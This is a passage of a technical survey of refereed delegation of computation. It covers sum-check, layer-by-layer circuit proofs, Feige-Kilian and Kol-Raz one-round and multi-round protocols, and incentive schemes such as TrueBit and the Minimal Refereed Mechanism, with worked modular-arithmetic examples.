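In the hash-based protocol, a server commits to its memory with a Merkle root. The one-round protocol instead represents each list of values as a polynomial, and the client asks for the polynomial's value at random points.

Take the memory from the first section, with the words 5, 8, 2 and 7, and number the words with two bits: (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Working modulo 101, the polynomial

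$$W(x,y) = 5 - 3x + 3y + 2xy$$

has exactly these four values at the four positions. But $x$ and $y$ can also be any other numbers from 0 to 100, and $W(3,4)$, for example, is 32. $W$ is the low-degree extension of the list. In general, one chooses a field $F$, a small subset $H$ of it and a number of variables $m$ such that $H^m$ has at least as many points as the list has entries. Exactly one polynomial in $m$ variables has the right values on $H^m$ and a degree of at most $|H|-1$ in each variable.

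The extension makes small errors easy to find. If a server misreads the third word as 4, someone who checks one random word will miss the mistake three times out of four. But the mistake changes the polynomial by $2x(1-y)$, which is zero only if $x = 0$ or $y = 1$, so the true and false extensions agree at only 201 of the 10,201 points, or about 2 percent.

Every value of the extension is a weighted sum of the entries, with weights that depend only on the point. At (3,4) the weights are 6, −8, −9 and 12, so the value is $6\cdot5 - 8\cdot8 - 9\cdot2 + 12\cdot7 = 32$. A referee that holds the input can therefore compute one value of the input's extension in a single pass, in nearly linear time.

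### The sum-check protocol

Sum-check is an older protocol in which a single server proves the sum of a polynomial over all points of $H^m$. Suppose the polynomial is

$$g(x,y,z) = 3xy + 2yz + xz + 1$$

modulo 101, and the referee wants the sum over the eight points where each variable is 0 or 1. The correct sum is 20, but the server claims 23.

The referee first asks for the sum over $y$ and $z$ alone, as a polynomial in $x$. The correct polynomial is $8x+6$, and its values at 0 and 1 add up to 20. The server can't send it, because the referee checks that they add up to the claimed 23, so it sends a false polynomial such as $11x+6$. The referee then picks a random value for $x$, say 5. The false polynomial gives 61 there, so the server now has to defend the claim that $g(5,y,z)$ sums to 61 over the remaining variables. The procedure then repeats for $y$ and $z$:

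| Round | True polynomial | False polynomial | Random value | True result | False result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8x+6$ | $11x+6$ | $x=5$ | 46 | 61 |
| 2 | $32y+7$ | $47y+7$ | $y=9$ | 93 | 26 |
| 3 | $23z+35$ | $57z+35$ | $z=2$ | 81 | 48 |

At the end, the referee computes $g(5,9,2)$ itself, gets 81 instead of 48, and rejects. It has evaluated $g$ at one point instead of eight. With 40 variables, it would still need only one point, while the sum would have a trillion terms.

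The server avoids detection only if, in some round, the referee picks a value at which the false polynomial agrees with the true one. Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree at no more than $d$ values, so with $m$ variables the probability of this is at most $md/|F|$, which is 3/101 here.

As in the interactive proof for PSPACE, the referee has to wait for each polynomial before it reveals the next random number, so the protocol takes one round per variable. If the server had known that the referee would choose $x=5$, it could have sent $75x+75$. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 23 modulo 101, as required, and its value at 5 is the true one, 46. The server could then have answered truthfully in every later round, and the referee would have accepted 23.

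### Proving a circuit layer by layer

Goldwasser and colleagues use sum-check to prove the output of a circuit. Jin (2024), in *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems*, starts with two simpler ideas that fail. In the first, the verifier asks for the two inputs of the output gate, then for the four inputs of those gates, and so on, so the number of questions doubles with every layer. In the second, the verifier follows one randomly chosen input at each gate. If the server has lied about a single gate near the bottom of a circuit of depth $d$, the verifier reaches that gate with probability only about $1/2^d$.

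The solution is to ask about the low-degree extension of each layer, because one false gate value changes the extension almost everywhere. Number the layers from 0 at the output to $d$ at the input, and let $V_i$ be the extension of the list of gate values in layer $i$. Suppose that every gate is a NAND gate, which returns 0 if both its inputs are 1 and returns 1 otherwise. Any circuit can be rebuilt from such gates. Then

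$$V_{i-1}(z) = \sum_{u,w \in H^m} \varphi_i(z,u,w)\,\big(1 - V_i(u)V_i(w)\big).$$

Here $\varphi_i$ is a low-degree polynomial that describes the wiring. It equals 1 if gate $z$ takes its inputs from gates $u$ and $w$, and 0 for any other three gates. If $z$ is an actual gate, only one term of the sum remains, and it is the NAND of the two inputs.

The right-hand side is a sum over $2m$ variables that sum-check can handle. Sum-check reduces a claim about $V_{i-1}$ at one point to claims about $V_i$ at two random points, $u$ and $w$. To keep the number of claims from doubling, the verifier draws a line through both points, and the server sends the values of $V_i$ along the line as a polynomial in one variable.

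For example, suppose $V_i$ is the polynomial $W$ from above and the two points are (1,2) and (3,4). The line through them passes through $(1+2t,\ 2+2t)$ at position $t$, and substituting this into $W$ gives $8t^2+12t+12$. If this polynomial is correct, its values at $t=0$ and $t=1$, which are 12 and 32, settle both claims. To test it, the verifier picks a random position, say $t=3$, and then only has to verify that $W(7,8)$ is 19.

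After $d$ layers, the verifier has a claim about one point of $V_d$, the extension of the input, which it checks on its own. To pass this check, a server that starts with a false output must get from a false claim to a true one in some layer. Jin bounds the chance of this by $5md\delta/|F|$, where $\delta$ is the maximum degree of the wiring polynomials in each variable. The sum-checks contribute 4 of the factor 5, and the lines contribute 1.

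This takes many rounds. If each layer has about a million gates and $H$ is {0,1}, then $m = 20$, and each layer takes 40 rounds of sum-check and one round for the line. A circuit of depth 400 takes 16,400 rounds, or almost 14 minutes if each round takes 50 milliseconds.

### Evaluating the wiring without reading the circuit

The verifier also needs values of $\varphi_i$, but reading the circuit would take too long, so it relies on log-space uniformity. Goldwasser and colleagues have the server compute these values and prove them correct with a second, simpler instance of the same protocol.

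Jin describes a later construction by Oded Goldreich that lets the verifier compute them without help. The machine that writes out the original circuit has little memory, so it has only polynomially many configurations, and a table can record which one follows which. Squaring this table as a matrix shows which configuration comes two steps later, squaring the result shows which comes four steps later, and a logarithmic number of squarings covers the entire run. Goldreich's new circuit does these squarings to get a description of the original circuit, then feeds that description and the input to a universal circuit, which can imitate any other circuit. The new circuit isn't much larger or deeper than the original, and its wiring is so regular that a very short formula describes it.

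If a circuit has no short description, the verifier can still compute the values it needs before it knows the input, in time polynomial in the circuit size. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the verifier can use these values only once, because the server learns the random points during the first proof and could prepare for them in the second.

### Hiding the random numbers from one server

To finish in one round, the verifier has to send its random numbers before it sees any polynomials, but the server must not know them when it answers. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this with private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching one entry from a database without letting its owner find out which one. The server computes its answers to all the random numbers that might matter, and the verifier fetches only the answers to the ones it drew. This is feasible because each of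 the honest server's messages depends on only the last few random numbers, so the list of possible answers has polynomial length.

However, a server that can break the encryption will see the random numbers and can cheat as in the $75x+75$ example, so this protocol is only computationally sound. With a second server, the referee can hide the numbers without encryption.

### Feige and Kilian's one-round game

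Suppose two servers disagree about the sum of a polynomial $f$ over $H^k$. In the game that Feige and Kilian devised for refereed games, the servers send the same kind of partial sums as in sum-check, but the referee hides each point it wants to check on a random curve. A curve assigns to every position $t$ in the field a point whose coordinates are polynomials in $t$. The server sends the values of the partial sum along the whole curve, as a polynomial in $t$, without knowing which position the referee will check.

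Let $f_j(x_1,\dots,x_j)$ be the sum of $f$ over the remaining $k-j$ variables. Then $f_k$ is $f$ itself and $f_0$ is the disputed total. In the form that Kol and Raz use, server A gets lines and server B gets curves. The referee prepares them for $j = 1, 2, \dots, k$ as follows, starting with an empty list of coordinates, $a_0$:

1. It draws a random curve of degree $|H|$ for server B that passes through the point $(a_{j-1}, \alpha)$ at position $\alpha$, for every $\alpha$ in $H$.
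2. It picks a secret position $\gamma_j$ outside $H$ on this curve, and draws a random line for server A that starts, at position 0, from the point B's curve has at $\gamma_j$.
3. It picks a secret position $\delta_j$ other than 0 on A's line, and uses the point there as $a_j$.

It then sends A all the lines and B all the curves. Each server replies with the values of $f_j$ along its lines or curves.

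The referee checks the replies in the opposite order, starting from $f_k$, because it can compute $f(a_k)$ itself. A's polynomial for $f_k$ must have this value at $\delta_k$. If it does, the referee trusts the polynomial and uses its value at position 0 to check B's polynomial at $\gamma_k$. If B's polynomial also passes, the referee adds its values over the positions in $H$. The result should be $f_{k-1}(a_{k-1})$, and the referee uses it to check A's next polynomial. The checks continue in this way, and the first server to fail one loses.

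The program from the first section that adds up four words can serve as an example. Server A reports the correct total, 22, while B reports 24 because it has misread the third word. The disputed sum is that of $W$ over the four points with coordinates 0 and 1. Suppose the referee has drawn these questions:

| | Curve sent to B | B's secret position | Line sent to A | A's secret position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
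| $f_1$ | $t^2$ | 3 | $9-2t$ | 2 |
| $f_2$ | $(t^2-t+5,\ t^2)$ | 2 | $(7-t,\ 4+t)$ | 4 |

A's first line starts at 9, where B's first curve is when $t=3$. At position 2, the line is at 5, so B's second curve passes through (5,0) and (5,1) at positions 0 and 1. At position 2, that curve is at (7,4), where A's second line starts. That second line reaches (3,8) at position 4.

The checks go as follows, modulo 101:

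- The referee computes $W(3,8) = 68$. A has sent $52+12t-2t^2$ for its second line, which is 68 at position 4, so A passes.
- At position 0, A's polynomial is 52. B has sent $2t^4-2t^3+10t^2+3t-10$ for its second curve, which is also 52 at position 2, so B passes.
- B's values at positions 0 and 1 are 91 and 3, which add up to 94. For its first line A has sent $8t+78$, which is 94 at position 2, so A passes again.
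- At position 0, this polynomial is 78. The correct polynomial for B's first curve is $13-4t^2$, which is 78 at position 3, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 22. To get 24, B has sent $13-2t^2$, which is 96 at position 3. The referee rules against B.

### Why a liar cannot find the crossing

Each server learns something about the other's questions. B's second curve passes through (5,0) and (5,1), so B knows that A's first line passes through 5. But the line's slope was random, so the line was equally likely to reach 5 at the referee's chosen position from any starting point on B's first curve. B therefore learns nothing about the secret position on that curve. A knows that each of its lines starts on one of B's curves. Since these curves are random apart from the points the referee prescribed, A learns nothing from the starting points about the positions at which the referee will check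 its answers.

A false polynomial therefore passes only if it agrees with the true one at a position the server can't predict. If $f$ has degree at most $d$ in each of its $k$ variables, its values along a curve of degree $|H|$ form a polynomial of degree at most $|H|kd$. The two servers send $2k$ polynomials in total, so the referee rules for the liar with probability at most

$$2k \cdot \frac{|H|\,k\,d}{|F|} = \frac{|H| \cdot 2k^2 \cdot d}{|F|}.$$

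For $|H|=2$, $k=10$, $d=2$ and a field of $2^{20}$ elements, this bound is 800/1,048,576, or less than one in a thousand. The bound for ordinary sum-check is $kd/|F|$, which is forty times smaller here, but the referee can compensate by using a larger field. For a sum of a trillion terms, with $k=40$, the bound in the same field is about 1.2 percent. In a field of $2^{40}$ elements, it is about one in 86 million.

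### All layers in one round

Canetti and colleagues combine this game with the layer-by-layer proof. One of the servers is honest, so instead of checking every layer, the referee only needs to find two neighbouring layers where the servers agree on the lower one and disagree on the upper one.

For each layer $i$, the referee draws two random curves, one for each server, that cross at a secret point $z_i$. Each server sends the values of $V_i$ along its own curve. The referee also prepares a sum-check game for each layer, about the value of the extension at the secret point. The game for layer $i-1$ ends at two points $u$ and $w$ of layer $i$, and the referee makes one of the curves for layer $i$ pass through both. It sends everything at once and evaluates the replies as follows:

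1. It computes the extension of the input at $z_d$ and compares the result with both servers' polynomials. A server whose polynomial has a different value there loses.
2. It moves up towards the output and compares the two polynomials for each layer at their crossing point, until it reaches a layer where they differ. There must be one, since the servers disagree about the output. Call it layer $i-1$.
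3. The servers agree at the crossing point of layer $i$, and the honest server's polynomial is correct. The other polynomial is therefore almost certainly correct too, because the dishonest server didn't know where the curves crossed. The referee can read off $V_i(u)$ and $V_i(w)$ from the curve that passes through $u$ and $w$.
4. With these two values and the wiring polynomial, it computes the final value of the sum-check game for layer $i-1$. It checks the servers' replies in that game, and the server that fails loses.

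The referee ignores the replies in all the other games. It asked for them only because it couldn't know in advance where the servers would differ. False answers about layers further up don't matter either, just as the binary search never looks at most of the false configurations in a trace.

A sum-check game is about the value at $z_{i-1}$, but a server that knew this point would know where the curves cross. Kol and Raz avoid this problem in their related protocol by having a server with a curve answer for all points on that curve at once. Its replies are then polynomials in two variables, the position on the layer's curve and the position in the sum-check game, and the referee substitutes both secret positions afterwards.

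### What each party has to do

For a circuit of size $s$ and depth $d$, the referee's running time is $n$ times a polynomial in $d$ and $\log s$, which is $n \cdot \text{polylog}(n)$ when the depth is polylogarithmic. The referee spends most of this time computing one value of the input's extension. The messages grow in proportion to the depth because the referee must send questions about every layer. But the circuit of depth 400 that took 16,400 rounds with one server now takes only one round.

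The honest server's running time is polynomial in $s$. This is far less work than the older refereed games required, but it can still be much more than running the program. Converting a circuit to layers can square its size in the worst case, so a million gates could become a trillion. The formula for one layer of a million gates also runs over a trillion pairs of gates, of which all but about a million contribute nothing, and a server must organise the computation well to skip them. In the hash-based protocol, by contrast, a dispute at most doubles the server's running time, apart from the hashing. Goldwasser and colleagues credit Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler with the first implementation of a delegation system, which was based on the single-server proof.

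### Keeping the questions private

The one-round protocol fails if a dishonest server finds out what the referee asked the honest one. Suppose B learns A's first line in the example, $9-2t$. The referee will compare the answers at the start of the line, which is the point 9, and B's curve $t^2$ reaches 9 at positions 3 and 98. So B sends $20+85t^2$, which has the correct value, 78, at both positions. The polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are 20 and 4, which add to 24. All the checks succeed, and the referee accepts the wrong total.

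With two servers, a proof can depend on what each server knows separately, even though refereed delegation allows dishonest servers to communicate. If one server is dishonest, the other is honest and doesn't pass on its questions, so the two cannot collude. Kol and Raz instead assume that the provers do not communicate.

With more than two servers, several liars can share all their questions, so the referee has to draw new curves independently for each pair. The questions from one game are then useless in another, even though all the games run in the same round. If the referee sent A and a third server, C, the same lines to save effort, C could pass them to B, and B could then defeat A.

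The referee also needs a line that the dishonest server can't tap. If the referee sends its questions over the internet with ordinary encryption, the protocol is only computationally sound, like the hash-based one, because a server that intercepts the messages and can break the encryption will learn the curves. To keep the statistical guarantee, the referee needs a physically separate connection or a one-time pad, which is a random key, as long as the message, shared beforehand with the server receiving it.

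In the hash-based protocol, all messages can be public, so a program on a blockchain can act as referee, and anyone can repeat its checks later. The one-round protocol can't use such a program as referee, because everybody could read its questions before the servers answered. An outsider who sees the full record afterwards also has to trust the referee, because it could have helped B win with a false answer by secretly telling B where the curves would cross.

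## Trading rounds for communication in circuit evaluation, 2011 to 2014

In the one-round protocol, the referee has to send questions about every layer of the circuit because it can't know where the servers will disagree. For a circuit with 10,000 layers, most of the answers don't matter. Kol and Raz showed that with a few more rounds, the referee can first find the disputed part of the circuit and then send the full set of questions for only that part.

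### One look at the input

Kol and Raz assume that the referee knows the circuit but not the input $x$. The referee can read the low-degree extension of $x$ at only one random point, however long $x$ is.

One number is enough because the layer-by-layer proof ends with a claim about a single point of the input's extension, and the extension of a false input differs from the true one at almost every point. For a circuit of size $2^{20}$, Kol and Raz choose a field with at least 480,000 elements, so the two extensions agree at no more than about one point in 5,000.

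With two or more rounds, the referee may not have to read the input. Both servers send it the value at the random point, and if they agree, the value is correct because one of them is honest. If they disagree, the referee uses the true value to identify the dishonest server, which settles the dispute.

The point depends only on the referee's coin tosses, so a client could compute the value while uploading a file, delete the file, and still settle one dispute about it later.

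### What an extra round saves

For a circuit of size $s$ and depth $d$, and any whole number of rounds $r$ from 1 to $\log_2 d$, Kol and Raz give a protocol in which all parties together exchange

$$d^{1/r} \cdot \text{polylog}(s)$$

bits. For a circuit of depth 10,000, the factor $d^{1/r}$ is as follows:

| Rounds | Depth factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 4 | 10 |
| 13 | 2 |

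Adding a second round cuts communication by 99 percent, and later rounds save much less. With about $\log d / \log\log s$ rounds, the depth factor is at most a power of $\log s$, so total communication is polylogarithmic in $s$. The single-server protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum takes $d \cdot \text{polylog}(s)$ rounds and as many bits of communication.

Extra rounds also make deep circuits manageable. A program that runs for $2^{40}$ steps, each depending on the last, may need a circuit with about that many layers. The depth factor is then about a trillion with one round but only 16 with ten. Every problem solvable in polynomial time has a log-space uniform circuit of polynomial size, so a referee can delegate any of them in roughly logarithmically many rounds without relying on a hash function. Bisection covers the same problems but does rely on one, so it is only computationally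 sound.

The referee errs with probability at most $1/\log_2 s$, which is 5 percent for a circuit of size $2^{20}$. Running 11 copies in parallel reduces this high error rate to about one in 7,000, by the parallel repetition theorem of Canetti and colleagues. In the one-round case, the bound doesn't grow with the depth, because the referee checks the replies from the input towards the output and the first false polynomial will almost certainly fail the check. In the single-server proof, a lying server gets a new chance to escape detection at every layer, so the field has to grow with the depth.

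### Searching for the disputed layers

Layer 0 is the output and layer $d$ is the input. To ask about a layer, the referee draws a random curve and picks a secret position on it. Server B gets the curve and replies with a polynomial that gives the layer's extension along the curve. Server A gets only the point at the secret position and replies with one number.

Suppose a layer holds the values 5, 8, 2 and 7, with the extension $W(x,y) = 5-3x+3y+2xy$ modulo 101. The referee sends B the line $(1+2t,\ 2+2t)$, a simple curve, and sends A the point (7,8), which is on the line at $t=3$. A replies 19. The correct reply for B is $8t^2+12t+12$, which also equals 19 at $t=3$. If B uses 4 instead of 2 for the third value, it gets $4t+10$, which equals 22 at $t=3$, and the referee detects the disagreement. The true and false polynomials agree only at $t=50$, and the referee doesn't reveal to B which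 $t$ it will check.

With $r$ rounds, the protocol runs as follows:

1. The referee divides the circuit into about $d^{1/r}$ blocks of equal depth and asks both servers about the layers at the boundaries, including the input and the output.
2. If the servers agree on the output, it accepts their answer. If they disagree on the input layer, it looks at the input and believes the server that was right.
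3. Otherwise, there is a block with agreement at the boundary nearer the input and disagreement at the boundary nearer the output. The referee divides this block in the same way and asks again.
4. After $r-1$ rounds of searching, it uses the last round to run the one-round protocol on the block that remains.

If several blocks qualify in item 3, the referee should choose the one nearest the input. Each false polynomial gives B a chance to match the correct value by luck, and under this rule only the first one counts.

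For a circuit of depth 10,000 and four rounds, the search might go like this:

| Round | Layers the referee asks about | Servers agree at | Servers disagree at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | every 1,000th | 7,000 | 6,000 |
| 2 | every 100th between those | 6,400 | 6,300 |
| 3 | every 10th between those | 6,380 | 6,370 |
| 4 | all from 6,380 to 6,370 | | |

Kol and Raz use $2\lceil d^{1/r}\rceil$ blocks, or 20 instead of 10 in this case, so that rounding can't leave too many layers for the last round.

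### Settling the last block

The referee treats the remaining block as a separate circuit, with layer 6,380 as its input and layer 6,370 as its output. It doesn't know the possibly millions of values in layer 6,380, but the one-round protocol requires only one value of the input's extension, and the servers have already agreed on that value. The protocol therefore works just as well from the middle of a circuit as from the real input.

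The game gives the referee the value of layer 6,370's extension at the disputed point. If it matches the number A sent during the search, the referee accepts A's answer for the whole computation. Otherwise, it accepts B's.

### Layers instead of time steps

Bisection has to continue until one step is left, because the referee checks that step itself. The search over layers can stop earlier, because the one-round protocol can settle a whole block. Narrowing the search to a single layer would gain little, since that layer may contain millions of gates, still too many for the referee to evaluate.

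A parallel computation can have far fewer layers than steps. The OR of $2^{20}$ bits takes about a million steps on one processor, so bisection takes 20 queries. A balanced tree computes it in only 20 layers, and the referee can ask about all of them at once.

A Merkle root commits a server to its entire memory, but the layer search has no such commitment. The referee tests B's polynomial at only one position, so B must not learn which one. If B knew that A had received the point (7,8), it could send $4t+7$, a false polynomial with the correct value, 19, at position 3. The referee would record an agreement and then use false values from elsewhere on the line.

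### How much each party computes

For an arbitrary circuit, the referee and the honest server in Kol and Raz's protocol both run in time polynomial in $s$, so the protocol saves communication but not necessarily computation. If the circuit is log-space uniform, the referee's time falls to $d^{1/r} \cdot \text{polylog}(s)$, plus the time to compute the value of the input's extension. The error bound doubles to $2/\log_2 s$, and the honest server's time remains polynomial in $s$.

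To achieve this, the referee prepares questions only for the layers it asks about. It also has to avoid computing the wiring polynomials, which describe how the gates are connected. For each layer in the last block, it needs the value of such a polynomial at three secret points, which are $z$ in that layer and $u$ and $w$ in the layer below. Computing this value directly may take time polynomial in $s$, even if the circuit is log-space uniform. But it takes very little memory, so the servers can compute it and the referee can settle any disagreement with another one-round game.

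The simplest version adds two rounds. In the first, the referee reveals the three points for each layer in the block and asks both servers for the values. If the servers disagree about any of them, the referee picks one disputed value and plays a game about it in the second round. It can't reveal the points earlier, because a dishonest server could use them to cheat in the main game.

Kol and Raz fit both extra rounds into the last of the $r$ rounds. By then, B knows $u$, $w$ and a curve through $z$, while A knows $z$ and a line through the combined point $(u,w)$. Each server can therefore report the wiring values along its whole curve or line, and the referee picks the value it needs. This removes one extra round with little extra communication.

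To remove the other round, the referee sends questions in advance for every dispute that could arise. A possible dispute consists of a layer, a position on the server's own curve or line, and the two values that the servers might claim. For either server, the number of possible disputes per layer is the cube of the field size. This is polylogarithmic in $s$, as the theorem requires, but for a circuit of size $2^{20}$ it means that each server gets questions for more than $10^{17}$ games per layer. A practical system would do better to keep the additional round.

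Feige and Kilian's original game could also take the honest server more than polynomial time in $s$. Kol and Raz therefore settle the wiring disputes with their own one-round protocol, applied to a shallow circuit that computes the wiring. That circuit's wiring is simple enough for the referee to evaluate directly.

### Two players who each hold half the input

Kol and Raz also apply the protocol to communication complexity, which studies how many bits two players must exchange to compute a function when each holds half of the input. Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson had suggested a version of this model with two competing provers who know both halves. One prover tries to convince the players that the result is 0, and the other that it is 1.

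The players can act as the referee together because each value of the extension is a weighted sum of the input. Suppose Alice holds 5 and 8, Bob holds 2 and 7, and they want to know $W(3,4)$. The weights at this point are 6, −8, −9 and 12. Alice computes $6\cdot5 - 8\cdot8 = -34$. Bob computes $-9\cdot2 + 12\cdot7 = 66$ and sends it to Alice, who adds the two numbers and gets 32. Bob needs to send only one number, however long the input is.

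Any function with a circuit of size $s$ and depth $d$ therefore has an $r$-round protocol in this model that exchanges $d^{1/r} \cdot \text{polylog}(s)$ bits. A proof that every one-round protocol for a function must exchange more than polylogarithmically many bits would show that the function has no circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth, and so is not in NC.

Such a proof would have to deal only with messages, not with all the ways of connecting gates. Aaronson and Wigderson had already found one-round protocols with polylogarithmic communication for every problem solvable in logarithmic memory. Kol and Raz extend this to NC, which includes those problems, so a lower bound in the model would now rule out a larger class of circuits. They present proving such a bound as a possible research direction and do not prove one for any particular function.

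### Who found the one-round protocol first

*Cryptography and Security in Clouds* (Davenport, 2011) contains notes from a workshop in Zurich on 15 and 16 March 2011, where Canetti, Riva and Rothblum presented their work on delegation to two or more clouds. The notes cover the hash-based protocol, which has a logarithmic number of rounds, and an unconditionally sound protocol for log-space uniform NC, but they do not give the number of rounds for the second.

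Kol and Raz posted their preprint on 14 September 2011, and a different archive received the preprint by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum on 22 September. Kol and Raz note, in both their preprint and the 2014 journal version, that Canetti, Riva and Rothblum "independently obtained" a similar one-round result, along with the idea of delegating computation to competing clouds. Canetti and his coauthors describe the one-round case as an alternative exposition of their own protocol.

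Both accounts can be true, because two groups can arrive at the same protocol independently. Both groups started from the layer-by-layer proof of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum and the game of Feige and Kilian. Canetti's group was the first to present such a result publicly, but Kol and Raz's preprint came out eight days before theirs. Only Kol and Raz contributed the trade-off between rounds and communication.

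### The three protocols compared

*Refereed delegation of computation* contains both bisection and the one-round protocol. The $r$-round protocol is from Kol and Raz. In the table, $T$ is the number of steps in the program, $S$ is the size of its memory in words, and $h$ is the length of a hash in bits.

| | Bisection | One-round | $r$-round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic assumption | collision-resistant hashing | none | none |
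| Functions covered | all efficiently computable functions | log-space uniform NC circuits | circuits of any depth, but the referee is fast only if they are log-space uniform |
| Rounds | about $\log_2 T$ | 1 | $r$, from 1 to $\log_2 d$ |
| Communication in bits | proportional to $h(\log T + \log S)$ | $d \cdot \text{polylog}(s)$ | $d^{1/r} \cdot \text{polylog}(s)$ |
| Must messages be private? | no | yes | yes |

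## Servers that cheat for profit, 2017 to 2024

Every protocol so far relies on at least one honest server. If all the servers return the same wrong answer, no dispute starts and the referee accepts it.

Servers may agree on a wrong answer because they colluded on it in advance. They may also make the same mistake unknowingly, for example because they run the same faulty software or sit in the same badly maintained data centre. Lazy servers may agree because they skip the computation and send a guess or a copy of somebody else's answer.

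Fines do little against shared bugs, because an operator that doesn't know about a bug has no reason to change anything. Ye and colleagues warn that when all operators run the same program, a bug in it can produce a false result that nobody disputes, and users can lose money. Having several teams write the software independently should help, but Ye and colleagues cite Knight and Leveson's argument that this isn't worth the effort because separate teams tend to make related mistakes. Specular avoids most of that effort by reusing existing Ethereum programs. Ethereum has survived occasional bugs that disabled many computers at once, because others were running different software.

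### What a deposit can do

Laziness and collusion are choices, so payments can influence them. As an illustration, suppose a server receives 10 for a result and spends 6 on computing it, so honest work earns 4. Guessing costs nothing, but the referee catches a guess with probability $p$. The server then gets no payment and loses a deposit $d$. On average a guess earns $10(1-p) - pd$, which is less than 4 if

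$$d > \frac{6 - 10p}{p}.$$

With $p = 0.1$ the deposit must exceed 50, and with $p = 0.01$ it must exceed 590. If $p$ is above 0.6, the server needs no deposit, because the risk of losing the payment is enough to deter it.

The value of $p$ depends on what the other server does. If that server runs the program, a guess will almost never match a result that is a long file, but it will match a yes-or-no result about half the time. If both servers have agreed to cheat, $p$ is zero and no deposit helps. Lazy servers can get close to this without talking to each other, for instance if they both answer "no" to every question.

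### Why checkers stop checking

A customer could also hire one server and let others check its work. Teutsch and Reitwießner designed TrueBit, their system for Ethereum, this way. They consider it unrealistic to assume that a large public network will always have an honest server, because few people would keep checking others' results without pay.

Paying a fee for each check doesn't solve this, since a checker can collect the fee without checking anything. Paying only for errors found doesn't work well either. If the deposits deter cheating, there are hardly any errors to find, so the checkers stop checking and cheating becomes safe again.

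TrueBit therefore creates errors on purpose. The server that solves a task prepares a correct and an incorrect result. In about one in a thousand tasks, chosen at random, it must publish the incorrect one, and a checker who reports the error wins a jackpot. The jackpot has to cover all the checks that found nothing, so if a check costs 6, the jackpot must be at least 6,000. TrueBit pays out at most a third of its fund at a time, so the fund must hold at least 18,000.

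Large jackpots invite a different kind of cheating, in which a solver could pay a deposit of 10, publish a wrong result, report it under another name and win 1,000. Deposits must therefore be larger than the expected jackpot. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would have to pay an extra 500 to 5,000 percent of the cost of the computation, which is 30 to 300 in the example above, while a second server would charge 10. Kong and colleagues add that solvers in TrueBit would still do best by guessing occasionally.

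### Rewarding the server that betrays the other

Two servers are also about as many as a customer can afford. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, estimated that companies save 50 to 69 percent by moving their computing to the cloud. Hiring two clouds for the same task would then cost 62 to 100 percent as much as doing the work in-house, and three would cost 93 to 150 percent as much. But two servers can easily collude, so Dong and colleagues made it profitable for each to betray the other.

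The "Prisoner's contract" is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. Each server puts down a deposit. If their results match, each gets its payment and its deposit back. If the results differ, a trusted third party runs the whole program again, and any server that sent a false result loses its deposit. If the other server was honest, it receives its payment and whatever remains of the cheat's deposit after the third party's fee.

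To continue the illustration, let the third party charge 25 and each deposit be 40. The servers then earn the following amounts, with A's listed first:

| | B computes | B sends the agreed false result |
|---|---|---|
| A computes | 4, 4 | 19, −40 |
| A sends the agreed false result | −40, 19 | 10, 10 |

Both servers would earn more by cheating together than by working honestly. But if A expects B to cheat, A can earn 19 instead of 10 by sending the true result, and the same holds for B. Dong and colleagues prove that they both compute honestly if the deposit exceeds the cost of computing plus the third party's fee, which is 31 here.

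### The Minimal Refereed Mechanism

The Prisoner's contract needs a third party that can run the entire program. In 2019, Kong and colleagues replaced it with a referee that searches committed traces, and called the result the Minimal Refereed Mechanism. It works as follows:

1. The referee picks a hash function and gives both servers the program. Each server privately reports its result, the number of steps $t$, and the Merkle root of its whole trace.
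2. If the reports are equal, each server receives $d_1(t) = M(t) + b$, where $M(t)$ is the cost of the honest computation, including the hashing, and $b$ is a profit.
3. If they differ, the referee searches for the first difference in the traces and declares each server a winner or a loser. A winner receives $d_2 = 2(M_c + M_{ap}) + 2b$ and a loser receives nothing. $M_c$ is the most that the honest computation can cost, and $M_{ap}$ is the most that an honest server can spend on the dispute.

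If the computation costs 6, the profit is 4 and the cost of a dispute is negligible, each server is paid 10 when their reports match, and a server that wins a dispute is paid 20. If the other server sends a false report that the two agreed on, a server earns 10 by sending the same report and $20 - 6 = 14$ by telling the truth. The servers don't have to pay a deposit.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. Kong and colleagues prove that if the hash is long enough, both servers report truthfully in every Nash equilibrium. The hardest case is when both servers cheat but send different reports, because the search may favour either one. Let $q_A$ be the probability that this happens and only A wins, and $q_B$ the probability that it happens and only B wins. If A worked honestly instead, it would always win, wasting at most 6 when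 it would have won anyway and gaining 14 when it would have lost. Leaving aside lucky guesses and hash collisions, A has no reason to switch to honest work only if $6q_A \ge 14q_B$. For B the condition is $6q_B \ge 14q_A$. Both can hold only if $q_A$ and $q_B$ are zero. The factor of 2 in $d_2$ ensures that the gain is always larger than the waste.

Honest work is not a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the other server does. If B stops after 1,000 steps and reports what it has as the result, A can win by running 1,001 steps, even if the full program takes a million. The equilibrium is also not subgame perfect, which would require honesty to be the best choice at every point the game could reach. If both servers have agreed on a false configuration at step 500, a server does better to compute step 501 from it than to report the true configuration at step 501. Kong and colleagues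 argue that this doesn't matter, because servers that report truthfully never get into such a dispute. Dong and colleagues achieve a stronger equilibrium, called a sequential equilibrium, in which each choice is best given what the player believes about earlier moves, but they need the third party for it.

For a program with $T$ steps and $S$ words of memory, the referee needs only $O(\log S + \log T)$ time and space, and if the servers are rational it just compares two reports. Updating a Merkle tree after every step increases the servers' work by a factor of $\log S$, and the customer has to pay for this. A customer with many tasks can save almost half the cost by giving most of them to only one server.

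### A contract to collude and a contract to betray

Kong and colleagues allow the servers to talk to each other, but not to make binding promises. This restriction matters because, as Newcastle University's *Smart Counter-Collusion Contracts for Verifiable Cloud Computing (2/2)* (2017) explains, a selfish player won't believe a promise unless breaking it would leave the player who made it worse off. Smart contracts make binding promises possible, and Dong and colleagues show how two servers could use a smart contract to defeat the Prisoner's contract.

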